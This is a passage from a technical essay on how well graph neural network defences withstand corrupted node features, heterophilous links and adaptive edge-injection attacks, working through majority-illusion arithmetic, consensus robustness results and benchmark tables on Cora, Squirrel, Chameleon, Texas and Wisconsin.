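$$P_k(\epsilon)=\sum_{m>k/2}\binom{k}{m}\epsilon^m(1-\epsilon)^{k-m}.$$

If a node has three neighbours and the corruption rate is 10%, the chance that exactly two neighbours are corrupt is 2.7% and the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%, so the chance of at least two is 2.8%.

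| Neighbours | 10% corrupt | 30% corrupt | 60% corrupt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.9% | 73.3% |

Going from three neighbours to nine cuts the risk of a corrupt majority by a factor of about 31 when 10% of nodes are corrupt, but only by a factor of about 2 when 30% are. Once more than half of the nodes are corrupt, extra neighbours increase the risk.

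Corrupt nodes, which most need repair, are the least likely to have a majority of clean vectors if the method also counts the node's own vector, as the median and the Soft Medoid do. With three neighbours, one corrupt neighbour is then enough to make two of the four vectors corrupt, which is the breakdown point. At a corruption rate of 10%, the chance of this is 27.1% instead of 2.8%.

### Low-degree nodes and corrupt hubs

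The average number of neighbours is a poor guide to the risk of a corrupt majority, because nodes with few neighbours account for most of that risk. Suppose 10% of nodes are corrupted at random, and half the nodes in the graph have one neighbour while the other half have nine. The average is five, and if every node had five neighbours, 0.9% of them would face a corrupt majority. In the uneven graph, 10% of the nodes with one neighbour and 0.09% of the nodes with nine face one, which is about 5% of all nodes.

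Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, give a general formula for this share. They studied how often a rare trait appears common among a person's friends, but the arithmetic is the same if the trait is corruption. If a fraction $p(k)$ of nodes have $k$ neighbours, the share of nodes with a corrupt majority is

$$\sum_k p(k)\,P_k(\epsilon_k),$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the chance that a neighbour of such a node is corrupt. This chance equals the overall rate only if corruption has nothing to do with the links.

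The share of corrupt neighbours can be much higher if the corrupt nodes are hubs, since a hub is a neighbour of many nodes. Suppose that 5% of nodes are corrupt and have ten times the average number of links. They hold half of all link ends, so in a randomly wired graph, half of a typical node's neighbours are corrupt. In simulated networks with a few large hubs, Lerman and colleagues found that a trait held by only 5% of nodes could be in the majority among the neighbours of 60% to 80% of nodes. In a real network of political blogs, a trait held by 20% of nodes could be in the majority among the neighbours of around 60% to 70% of nodes.

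Small graphs show the same effect. In the karate club network, *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a trait to 8 of the 34 members. For 24 of the other 26, at least half of their friends then have the trait.

The effect is strongest where hubs link mainly to nodes with few links. It was weaker in a network of physicist co-authors, where well-connected authors tended to work with each other. A GCN also reduces a corrupt hub's influence by giving hubs less weight, whereas a plain median weights all neighbours equally.

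*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nodes in a random graph receive one of two opinions independently, the probability that most nodes have a false majority among their neighbours goes to zero as the graph grows. If the opinion depends on a node's number of links, this probability can go to one in graphs with large hubs, but not in graphs where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. Even when corruption is independent, some nodes still have a corrupt majority among their neighbours. At a corruption rate of 10%, this is true of about 2.8% of nodes with three neighbours, however large the graph.

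### Corruption in clusters

Corruption may also spread along links or affect a whole group of connected nodes. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* criticises earlier defences for assuming that feature errors are independent of the graph. In its more realistic scenario, wrong features lead to wrong links and wrong labels. For instance, a false user profile may attract friendships that the true one would not.

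When corrupt nodes cluster together, they have more corrupt neighbours than sound nodes do. Suppose that 10% of nodes are corrupt, every node has three neighbours, and each neighbour of a corrupt node is corrupt with a probability of 60%. Each link between a corrupt node and a sound node counts once for each group, so a sound node's neighbour is corrupt only 4.4% of the time.

| | Independent corruption | Clustered corruption |
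|---|---:|---:|
| Sound node has a corrupt majority | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Corrupt node has a corrupt majority | 2.8% | 64.8% |

When corrupt nodes are clustered, uncorrupted nodes are safer because fewer of them have a corrupt neighbour. But about two thirds of the corrupt nodes can no longer recover their features from a majority of their neighbours, and having more neighbours would not help.

Clusters of outliers arise naturally in homophilous graphs. Song and Wang (2022), in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, consider nodes whose true class is absent from the training labels, such as neuroscience papers that a web crawler has added to a collection on AI. These nodes have genuine features but are outliers for the classifier. They prove that if links mostly join nodes of the same class, most links also join outliers to outliers or ordinary nodes to ordinary nodes. They add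 that there may be as many outliers as nodes of interest.

Such clusters are easier to detect than to repair. On Cora, a GCN identified the outliers much better than an MLP did, because smoothing makes neighbouring outliers reinforce each other's scores. Removing the links between outliers and ordinary nodes improved detection, but removing the links within either group made it much worse. The outliers did little harm to the classification of the other nodes. Cutting every link to them raised a GCN's accuracy only from 92.0% to 92.7% on Cora and from 81.2% to 83.2% on a network of computer products.

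### What a corrupt majority does to a correct node

In the running example, $v$ has the correct value 1.0. Suppose three of its five neighbours now have the value 10 and the other two have 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows what several defences do to $v$.

| Method | Result for $v$ |
|---|---:|
| Average of all six values | 5.45 |
| Median of all six values | 5.5 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 6.0 |
| Clipping $v$ around its neighbours' average, radius 0.5 | 5.84 |
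| Clipping $v$ around its neighbours' median, range set by the MAD | 10 |
| Clipping the neighbours around $v$, radius 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Link filter with the MCP penalty, $\gamma=3$ | 0.9 |

The median is halfway between 1.0 and 10, which is no better than the average. The clipping rule with the median and the MAD handled a single bad neighbour perfectly, but now it does the most damage. Three of the five neighbours have exactly the value 10, so their median is 10 and their MAD is zero, and the rule clips any other value to 10.

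The last two methods keep $v$ close to its correct value because they compare each neighbour with $v$. If $v$ is corrupt, the same comparison leaves it at or near its bad value, even when all its neighbours are sound. A node with corrupt features and mostly corrupt neighbours has no reliable reference for repair.

One bad value is enough to corrupt a node with a single neighbour. If the node has the correct value 1.0 and its neighbour has 10, their average is 5.5. Clipping with a radius of 0.5 then moves the node to 5.0, so the filter corrupts a correct value. If the neighbour stays at 10, further rounds take the node to 9.0, whereas APPNP with $\alpha=0.1$ would stop at 8.4. Clipping does worse here because it limits how far a node's input can move the average, even when that input is correct.

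### AirGNN at higher noise levels

AirGNN clips around an average, so it should get worse as more neighbours are corrupted. *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* reports tests on Cora with up to 30% of the test nodes replaced by random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Corrupted nodes, 20% noisy | Normal nodes, 20% noisy | Corrupted nodes, 30% noisy | Normal nodes, 30% noisy |
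|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APPNP | 19.3 | 62.2 | 17.8 | 53.0 |
| APPNP without residual | 38.1 | 59.9 | 35.4 | 49.7 |
| AirGNN | 36.2 | 62.5 | 33.7 | 52.7 |

With 10% of the test nodes noisy, AirGNN led APPNP by about three percentage points on normal nodes. At 20%, the lead was gone. At 30%, AirGNN classified only 52.7% of the normal nodes correctly, compared with 83.9% of all test nodes on clean data. The normal nodes' own features were intact, so the loss came entirely from other nodes.

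Neighbourhoods with a corrupt majority are too rare to explain most of the effect. Cora has 1,000 test nodes, so corrupting 30% of them corrupts only 11% of the graph's nodes. At that rate, a node with three neighbours has a corrupt majority about 3% of the time. But a node with four neighbours has at least one corrupt neighbour more than a third of the time, and one is enough to shift an average. A defence that clips around an average therefore needs much cleaner neighbourhoods than one that clips around a median.

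The appendix attributes similar drops on five larger datasets to a $\lambda$ chosen on clean data. Retuning $\lambda$ for each noise level greatly improved accuracy on both normal and corrupted nodes of Coauthor CS, a network of researchers. Retuning $\alpha$ in APPNP raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on the corrupted nodes remained far behind. Each round feeds into the next, so a radius that suits the noise can stop corrupted nodes from distorting the averages in later rounds, although changing the radius does not correct a bad average.

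### Corrupt nodes that agree

Random noise is a mild test because the corrupt vectors differ from each other as much as from the correct ones. If $v$'s three bad neighbours have the values −8, 10 and 25 instead of 10 each, the median of the six values falls from 5.5 to 0.95 and the Soft Medoid falls from 6.0 to 0.91, although half of the inputs are still corrupt. The Soft Medoid did worse than the average when all three bad values were 10 because they agreed exactly while the correct values varied slightly, which made the bad ones look more central.

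If enough corrupt nodes agree, a correct node looks like the outlier. Gu and Zou (2023), in *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, calculated this for an autoencoder, the kind of network that MAGNET uses to flag errors. In their simplified case, all normal nodes share one feature vector, all outliers share another at right angles to it, and smoothing has reduced the whole graph to a single average. If a fraction $s$ of the nodes are outliers, the reconstruction errors are

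$$\sqrt2\,s \ \text{ for normal nodes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt2\,(1-s)\ \text{ for outliers}.$$

With 10% outliers, the error is 0.14 for normal nodes and 1.27 for outliers, so outliers are easy to recognise. With 30%, the errors are 0.42 and 0.99, and they become equal as the share approaches half. An autoencoder that ignored the links would have an error of 0 for normal nodes and 1 for outliers at any share below half.

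Corrupt features can also look ordinary. The tests of MAGNET swap a node's features for the most different ones among many candidates, which makes the corruption easy to detect. Gu and Zou found that the length of the feature vector alone separated such nodes from normal ones on Cora with an AUROC of 0.90, because the most different vector tends to be a long one. When they instead copied the features of a node many links away, length separated the nodes no better than guessing.

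### Injected nodes that resemble their neighbours

An attacker who can create accounts or publish papers does not need to alter existing nodes and can efficiently gain a local majority by injecting new ones. Five new nodes would increase the size of Cora by only 0.2%, but they would outnumber the genuine neighbours of a paper with four links.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares injecting new nodes with changing existing nodes and links. It proves that injection can do at least as much damage to an undefended linear GNN with the same or a smaller budget, because the attacker can choose the new nodes' features freely. But features chosen only for maximum damage become less and less similar to the target's. A filter such as GNNGuard then removes the new links easily, and injection does less harm than changing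 existing links.

Chen and colleagues restored the attack's effectiveness by adding a term that favours injected nodes whose features resemble the combined features of their neighbours. Each node does somewhat less damage but can get past the filter. In tests with 38 defended models on six datasets, this version broke the similarity-based defences and did more damage than earlier injection attacks, even though the attacker had no access to the defended models.

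In the running example, the link filter ignored three neighbours at 10, but it would let through neighbours at 2, and enough of those could still move $v$ across a class boundary.

### Conditions from distributed computing

Researchers in distributed computing have worked out which networks can tolerate bad neighbours. In the problem of resilient consensus, each node starts with a number, repeatedly exchanges values with its neighbours, and should end up agreeing with the other honest nodes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a trimming rule for the case where every honest node has at most $F$ bad neighbours:

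1. Discard the $F$ largest values among those above the node's own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
2. Do the same with the smallest values below the node's own.
3. Average the remaining values together with the node's own.

On any graph, the rule keeps the honest nodes' values within the range in which they started. In the example with three neighbours at 10 and $F=3$, node $v$ discards all five neighbours and stays at 1.0. If the defender instead assumes $F=1$, two of the bad values remain and $v$ moves to 5.5.

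Safety does not ensure that honest nodes use each other's values, since $v$ also discarded those of its two honest neighbours. Agreement requires the graph to have a property called robustness. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the rule leads to agreement if the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust, and that it can fail if the graph is not $(F+1)$-robust.

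A graph can be only 1-robust even when every node has links to half the graph. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, give an example with two equally large groups, where each node is linked to its whole group and to one node in the other. If the groups start with different values and $F=1$, every node discards the value from its one outside neighbour as extreme, so the groups never agree even if all nodes are honest. Zhang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a graph is $r$-robust is computationally intractable in general for $r$ of 2 or more.

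Clipping around a node's own value has similar guarantees, which depend on weights instead of counts. He and colleagues showed that the total share of bad nodes is irrelevant. What matters is $\delta_{\max}$, the largest weight that bad neighbours have at any honest node, and the connectivity $\gamma$ of the honest part of the network, which runs from 0 if it is disconnected to 1 if every node has a link to every other. With a suitable radius, one round brings the honest nodes closer together if

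$$\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving the connectivity therefore divides the tolerable weight of bad neighbours by four. Unlike trimming, this guarantee can hold even if bad nodes outnumber honest ones around some nodes, provided their links have little weight.

Poor connectivity can defeat every method. He et al. consider two large groups of nodes, A and B, joined by one link, and a bad node with one link to each group. Every node in A has the value 0. In one scenario, B also has the value 0 and the bad node imitates a third group with the value 1, so the true average is 0. In the other, B has the value 1 and the bad node imitates a group with the value 0, so the true average is 0.5. Group A receives the same information in both scenarios, so its estimate of the average must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

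*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* gives a sharper limit on the weight of bad neighbours relative to the connectivity of the honest nodes. In a fully connected network, the limit is one third of all nodes. In a sparse network, it depends on where the bad nodes are, so a network may withstand ten scattered bad nodes but fail against ten in chosen positions. The analysis also shows that one round can reduce the total error while several rounds increase it, because each round adds a little bias from the bad nodes.

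### What carries over to trained networks

The emphasis on each neighbourhood also applies directly to GNNs. Anyone proposing a defence should state how many corrupted neighbours, or how much weight from them, each node can withstand, because the corruption rate of the whole graph does not determine this limit.

Common benchmark graphs do not meet the formal conditions, however. An $r$-robust graph must be connected, and every node must have at least $r$ neighbours. The guarantee of agreement requires a 3-robust graph to tolerate even one bad neighbour per node, but the average Citeseer paper has only 2.8 neighbours. Cora is not even connected, since its largest connected part contains 2,485 of its 2,708 papers.

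Consensus also has a different goal from classification. It requires all honest nodes to reach one value, which in a classifier would be complete oversmoothing. Two groups that never agree are a failure in consensus, but may be the right result if they are two classes. The safety guarantee is also weak for word features. Every entry in Cora is 0 or 1, so staying within the range of correct values rules out almost nothing. The consensus proofs also don't cover the learned weights by which a GCN multiplies the vectors between rounds.

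Corrupt features are easier to handle than bad computers in one respect. A bad computer can send a different value to each neighbour in every round, whereas a corrupt node in a GNN starts with one false vector and then follows the same update rule as the others. LeBlanc and colleagues note that their method also covers nodes that start with a false value but behave normally afterwards. A residual connection removes part of this advantage because it brings the false value back in every round.

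Guarantees for trained GNNs come from other methods. *AGNNCert* (2025) provides deterministic guarantees against arbitrary changes to nodes, links and features by dividing the graph instead of trimming each neighbourhood. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies accuracy when an attacker makes changes of limited size to the training data. Even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node, all the GNNs tested had significantly higher certified accuracy than an MLP. Defending against errors of unlimited size therefore requires a sound majority, but the graph can still help when every labelled node is slightly wrong.

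## When connected nodes are unlike each other

A node's neighbours can be a poor guide to its features even in an uncorrupted graph. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (Gong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automated accounts on social networks, which tend to connect to human users instead of to each other. Averaging over neighbours makes such an account look human. A city's commuting network also connects unlike nodes, because its links run from residential areas to workplaces.

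### What averaging does at different levels of homophily

Suppose there are two equally common classes and one feature, which averages $+m$ in the first class and $-m$ in the second. Each node has $d$ neighbours, and a share $h$ of them belong to its own class. For a node in the first class, the average neighbour has the value $hm-(1-h)m=(2h-1)m$. Averaging the node with its neighbours therefore gives an expected value of

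$$m\,\frac{1+d(2h-1)}{d+1}.$$

If every node also has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging a node's features with those of its four neighbours reduces the noise's standard deviation to $0.45\sigma$ for any $h$, but the harm from averaging varies with $h$.

The last column of the table gives the share of nodes on the correct side of zero after averaging, when $\sigma=m$ and each neighbour independently has the node's class with probability $h$. Without averaging, this share is 84%.

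| $h$ | Expected value, $d=4$ | Signal relative to noise, compared with no averaging | Correct side of zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | $0.84m$ | 1.88 times | 95% |
| 0.5 | $0.2m$ | 0.45 times | 63% |
| 0.2 | $-0.28m$ | 0.63 times, with the wrong sign | 30% |

At $h=0.5$, the links carry no information about class, and averaging dilutes the node's own value with unrelated ones. At $h=0.2$, most neighbours belong to the other class, and their values outweigh the node's own. In this example, averaging improves on the node's own value only if $h$ is above about 0.73.

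The sign of the average also depends on the number of neighbours, so a classifier trained on the averages could not rely on a single rule, such as treating a negative value as a sign of the first class. At $h=0.2$, a node in that class has an expected value of $+0.2m$ if it has one neighbour and $-0.28m$ if it has four.

### Why disagreement stops being a warning sign

Clipping, gap-filling and link filters all treat a large difference between a node and its neighbours as suspicious. In the two-class example, a node with the correct value $m$ lies $2(1-h)m$ from its neighbours' expected average. If an error changes its value to $-m$, the distance becomes $2hm$.

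| $h$ | Distance of a correct node | Distance of a corrupt node |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | $0.2m$ | $1.8m$ |
| 0.5 | $1.0m$ | $1.0m$ |
| 0.2 | $1.6m$ | $0.4m$ |

At $h=0.9$, the corrupt node is nine times as far from its neighbours as the correct one. At $h=0.5$, the two are equally far, so distance cannot distinguish them. At $h=0.2$, the corrupt node is closer to its neighbours than the correct one is, and clipping with a radius of $0.5m$ would move the correct node from $m$ to $-0.1m$, across the class boundary, and leave the corrupt node at $-m$.

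Smoothing with a median has the same problem. With four neighbours and $h=0.2$, 82% of nodes have at least three neighbours from the other class, compared with 0.4% at $h=0.9$. These neighbours affect the median as a corrupt majority would, even though every value is correct.

Under heterophily, very large errors remain easy to find, but a defence may repair them badly. At $h=0.2$, a value of $10m$ would lie $10.6m$ from the neighbours' average, far beyond the usual $1.6m$. Replacing it with that average would give $-0.6m$, which is typical of the wrong class.

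### When heterophily can still be learned from

Strong heterophily is less of an obstacle than random links, because neighbours that reliably differ from a node still provide information about it. At $h=0.2$, subtracting the neighbours' values from the node's own value puts 89% of nodes in the example on the correct side of zero, compared with 84% when using the node's value alone. Adding the neighbours' values at $h=0.8$ gives the same 89%. At $h=0.5$, neither adding nor subtracting helps.

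With more than two classes, a low $h$ alone does not show whether neighbours are useful for inferring a node's class. If class A links mainly to class B, and class C mainly to class D, a node's neighbours reveal a great deal about its class. If each of five classes instead links evenly to the other four, $h$ is zero, but a neighbour rules out only its own class, leaving four possibilities.

The pattern must also hold throughout the graph. Gong and colleagues describe a measure called node homophily, which calculates the same-class share separately for each node and then averages the results:

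$$\mathcal H_{\text{node}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_v\frac{|\{u\in N(v):y_u=y_v\}|}{|N(v)|}.$$

Even this average can be misleading, because it equals 0.5 both when every node has an even mix of neighbours and when half the nodes link only to their own class and half only to the other. In the second case, subtracting neighbours' features would help the nodes that link to the other class but harm those that link to their own.

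A GCN adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own with positive weights before applying its weight matrix, so it cannot subtract the neighbours from the node. GraphSAGE concatenates the node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors, so its weight matrix can give the two opposite signs.

### How edge attacks change homophily

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, studied which links an attacker should change at different levels of homophily. Their theorems make strong simplifying assumptions:

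- A node's features contain a signal for its class plus a constant, and all nodes of one class have the same features.
- A share $h$ of every node's neighbours belong to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The GNN averages twice and has one weight matrix and no non-linear function.
- The nodes around the labelled ones all have the same degree as the target.
- The attacker changes a single link after training, and the GNN classifies the node at the other end correctly before the attack.

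On homophilous graphs, a change raises the attacker's objective only if it adds a link between classes or removes one within a class. However, many changes that lower homophily do not harm the prediction. Changing the target's own links does more damage than changing links further away.

On heterophilous graphs, the best change depends on the degrees of the two nodes. In the two-class example with $h=0.2$, one round of averaging gives a node of the target's own class a value of about $-0.28m$ if it has four neighbours, because the neighbours are mostly of the other class and outweigh the node's own feature. Linking the target to this node therefore adds a vector that resembles the other class. A node of the target's class with only one neighbour keeps a positive value, so linking to it helps the target.

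For $C$ classes, a target of degree $d$ and another node of degree $d_a$, Zhu and colleagues proved that harmful changes always increase heterophily if $d\le C-2$. If the target has more links than that, the direction reverses only when

$$d_a\ge\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

and $h$ is below a limit that is itself always less than $1/C$. With five classes and a target of degree 10, the other node needs at least seven links. If it has 20, the limit on $h$ is 0.084. Above the limit, this part of the theorem makes no prediction.

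The reversed case is therefore narrow. Pages in Texas have about 3.2 links on average, so with five classes many fall under the low-degree rule. Squirrel and Chameleon have $h$ just above 1/5, so the reversed case does not apply to them. Real graphs also break the assumption of an even mix of neighbours, but Zhu and colleagues found that the theorems still explained the attacks on real data if heterophily was defined by the GNN's predicted classes instead of the true ones. This also held for nodes that the GNN had misclassified before the attack.

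### Keeping a node's own vector separate

Because edge attacks leave a node's own features intact, Zhu and colleagues argued that a design already known to help under heterophily, combining the node's vector with its neighbours' only after separate aggregation, should also help against edge attacks. They compared a GCN-like average with the layer

$$\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)XW,$$

where $\bar A$ here takes the plain average over a node's neighbours without the node itself. The weight $\alpha$ belongs to the node's own vector. A plain average over a node and four neighbours corresponds to $\alpha=0.2$. The theorem states that a larger $\alpha$ strictly reduces the damage from a harmful change, under the same assumptions as before. It covers only $h>1/C$, so the evidence for heterophilous graphs comes from experiments.

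In those experiments, GNNs with separate aggregation outperformed GNNs without it under attack and had similar accuracy on clean data. The largest gains under attack were 40.0% on homophilous graphs and 48.9% on heterophilous ones. Combining the design with an existing defence gave up to 18.3% higher accuracy under attack than the best defended model without it.

Later results with GraphSAGE, which has this design, are mixed. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, it was the most robust of four undefended GNNs on the three citation networks. After poisoning with Nettack, it misclassified an average of 48% of the targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the others. On ogbn-arxiv, however, GraphSAGE misclassified 71% of the targets, compared with 59% for a GCN, when the SGA attack changed up to five links per target after training. That test used only one split of the data.

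Against feature corruption, a larger $\alpha$ has the same drawback as a residual connection.

### Edge attacks on Squirrel and Chameleon

Ngo and colleagues also tested defences on Squirrel and Chameleon. For each model, they chose target nodes that it classified correctly and measured the percentage it misclassified after the attack, so a low rate means that the defence worked. The table gives this rate after a single changed link, averaged over seven attacks.

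| Model | Cora, evasion | Squirrel, evasion | Squirrel, poisoning | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 38.9 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 43.8 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 12.3 |
| GRAND (random propagation in training) | 16.3 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
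| GARNET (rebuilds the graph) | 18.9 | 13.0 | 21.9 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| GCORN (constrains the weight matrices) | 22.3 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| RobustGCN (represents nodes as distributions) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| NoisyGNN (adds noise inside the network) | 23.7 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

A falling rate means fewer successful attacks, and in their main discussion Ngo and colleagues accordingly name RUNG as the best defence on these two graphs. The benchmark's appendix mistakenly describes GRAND and RUNG as deteriorating under heterophily because their rates fall, and RobustGCN and ElasticGNN as more resilient because theirs change less. RobustGCN is steady mainly in that it gives limited protection everywhere, and on Cora it does no better than a GCN. The clearest failure is NoisyGNN, which is more vulnerable than the undefended GCN on both graphs.

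A low rate does not prove that a model is useful, though. GNNGuard scores 0.0 on Chameleon only because it removed every link, which left nothing for the attacks to exploit. RUNG also cuts links between dissimilar nodes, which may partly explain its low rates. Because the test counts only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, a defence can score well while misclassifying most of the graph.

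GNNGuard's result on Squirrel is hard to interpret. Under most of the attacks, its rate was 35.7% after one changed link and still 35.7% after five, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If the changed links were causing the errors, changing more of them should normally cause more errors.

The average over seven attacks also includes some that hardly work on these graphs. Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation networks, but on Squirrel a single change affected only 1.9% of the GCN's targets. FGA, which chooses links by their gradients, affected 62.4%, and PR-BCD, a gradient attack designed for large graphs, affected 69.9%. The worst attack is therefore more useful to a defender than the average. For RUNG on Squirrel, the worst rate was 2.7% in evasion and 20.5% in poisoning.

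Undefended models were more sensitive to the first changed link under heterophily. Across the models and attacks, one changed link caused 34.0% of targets to be misclassified on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the homophilous ones. After five changes, the rate was higher on the homophilous graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9%. The two-class calculation suggests a reason for the early damage: when links are only weakly related to class, averaging leaves the classes close together, and a small change can push a node across the boundary between them.

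GCN-Jaccard has no results on either graph because of an error in its implementation. The benchmark's node counts match the unfiltered versions of both datasets, so the duplicate nodes may also have influenced the results.

### Swapped features on Texas and Wisconsin

The evidence on feature corruption matches the theory less closely. Zhou and colleagues repeated their feature-swapping test of MAGNET on Texas and Wisconsin. The table gives percentage accuracy and its standard deviation over ten runs.

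| Model | Wisconsin | Texas |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCN, clean data | 56.5 ± 5.3 | 65.1 ± 1.5 |
| GCN | 48.2 ± 3.2 | 58.9 ± 2.0 |
| GNNGuard | 46.9 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 0.8 |
| ElasticGNN | 53.3 ± 2.5 | 59.8 ± 3.2 |
| APPNP | 61.8 ± 5.2 | 59.5 ± 0.4 |
| AirGNN | 61.6 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 1.2 |
| MAGNET, every entry trusted | 55.5 ± 1.5 | 60.3 ± 1.7 |
| MAGNET, learned mask | 64.3 ± 2.6 | 60.8 ± 2.2 |
| MAGNET, perfect mask | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 60.5 ± 2.2 |

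On Wisconsin, AirGNN and MAGNET were more accurate on corrupted data than the GCN was on clean data. This is only weak evidence that smoothing-based repair can work under heterophily, because the test set is small. Wisconsin has 251 pages, so a 20% test set contains about 50, and each page accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy. AirGNN's lead over the clean GCN is two or three pages, which is less than the clean GCN's standard deviation, and MAGNET's lead is about four pages.

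The GCN is a weak baseline here as well. APPNP, which has no step for detecting corrupt features, also beat the clean GCN. Its residual connection preserves more of each page's own features, which helps when neighbours belong to other classes. MAGNET's gain may therefore come from using a more suitable model rather than from repairing the corruption. Its result with a perfect mask supports this explanation, since it reached 65.7%, while undoing the swaps exactly would only return the GCN to 56.5%.

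Adding the mask raised MAGNET's accuracy from 55.5% to 64.3% on Wisconsin, but by only half a point on Texas. On Texas, the defended models all scored between 59.2% and 60.8%, a difference of less than one page in a test set of about 37. None reached the clean GCN's accuracy of 65.1%, which is far below ExpectileGCN's on the same dataset.

### Even hops and middle frequencies

Some proposed remedies change the frequency filter instead of looking for suspicious nodes or links. Let $\bar A=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ again be the GCN's matrix without self-loops. Gong and colleagues give $\bar A$ as the common low-pass filter and $I-\bar A$ as the matching high-pass filter. The low-pass filter multiplies a pattern of frequency $\lambda$ by $1-\lambda$, and the high-pass filter multiplies it by $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 2.

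EvenNet, a GNN from 2022, uses only nodes that an even number of steps can reach:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,\bar A^{2k}X,$$

where the weights $w_k$ are learned. The idea resembles the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With two classes, a node two steps away has the same class with probability

$$h^2+(1-h)^2,$$

which is 68% both at $h=0.2$ and at $h=0.8$. Two-step neighbours therefore resemble the node in either case, and a model that relies on them can cope with a change from homophily to heterophily. The price on a strongly homophilous graph is that it ignores the best evidence. At $h=0.9$, 90% of direct neighbours share the node's class but only 82% of two-step neighbours do.

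Mid-GCN, from 2023, keeps the middle frequencies, on the premise that changes to links disturb them least. The simplest such filter is $I-\bar A^2$, which multiplies a pattern of frequency $\lambda$ by $\lambda(2-\lambda)$. It removes frequencies 0 and 2 and leaves frequency 1 unchanged.

If every node in the two-class example has ten links, and exactly a share $h$ of them lead to its own class, the difference between the classes has frequency $2(1-h)$. The table shows the factor by which each filter multiplies this difference, and how much of an error in a single node's features stays at that node.

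| Filter | Class difference, $h=0.9$ | $h=0.5$ | $h=0.2$ | Isolated error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-pass, $\bar A$ | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| High-pass, $I-\bar A$ | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Two steps, $\bar A^2$ | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| Middle frequencies, $I-\bar A^2$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

The high-pass filter strengthens the class difference under heterophily but removes none of the error. The middle-frequency filter removes 10% of it. Both filters may suit a graph with false links and correct features, but they do little to repair corrupt features.

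The two-step filter removes most of an isolated error and preserves the sign of the class difference at both $h=0.9$ and $h=0.2$. It is the only one of the four that could repair features in both kinds of graph without first learning which kind it has. EvenNet's $k=0$ term partly cancels this benefit because it adds back the node's own value.

Two-step averaging fails at $h=0.5$, where nodes at any distance are equally likely to belong to either class. It also quickly becomes less effective as the number of classes grows. If five classes each link evenly to the other four, a two-step neighbour has the node's class 25% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance.

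## Tests against attackers who know the defence

A link filter can stop every transfer attack in a test and still be easy to evade. Suppose a filter cuts any link between nodes whose values differ by more than 3, then takes a plain average. Node $v$ has the value 1.0, its five neighbours also average 1.0, and its predicted class changes if the average rises above 1.5.

An attacker who plans the attack against an undefended average links $v$ to a node with the value 10, which would raise the average to $(6+10)/7=2.3$. The filter cuts this link and would cut any number of similar ones. An attacker who knows about the filter chooses nodes with the value 3.5 instead. One such link raises the average to 1.36, and a second raises it to $(6+7)/8=1.63$, which changes the prediction. The filter increases the number of links needed from one to two, but judging by the transfer test, no number would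 seem to be enough.

### How an adaptive attack finds the links

A common way to find such links is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair as it is and 1 adds a missing link or deletes an existing one. If the matrix $P$ contains these numbers, the altered graph and the update are

$$A' = A + (1-2A)\odot P, \qquad P \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(P+\eta\,\nabla_P\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(f(A',X),y)\big),$$

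where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ brings $P$ back within the budget. At the end, the attack turns the fractional changes into whole ones. In a transfer attack, $f$ is a stand-in model. In an adaptive attack, it is the defended model with its filter, so the gradient favours links that the filter lets through.

A hard threshold can make this search fail when it relies on gradients, even if a harmful set of changes exists. A link that the filter has cut has no influence, so its gradient is zero, even if another change would bring the two nodes close enough for the link to survive. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve while computing the gradient gives the attacker a usable gradient again.

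### Seven defences tested again

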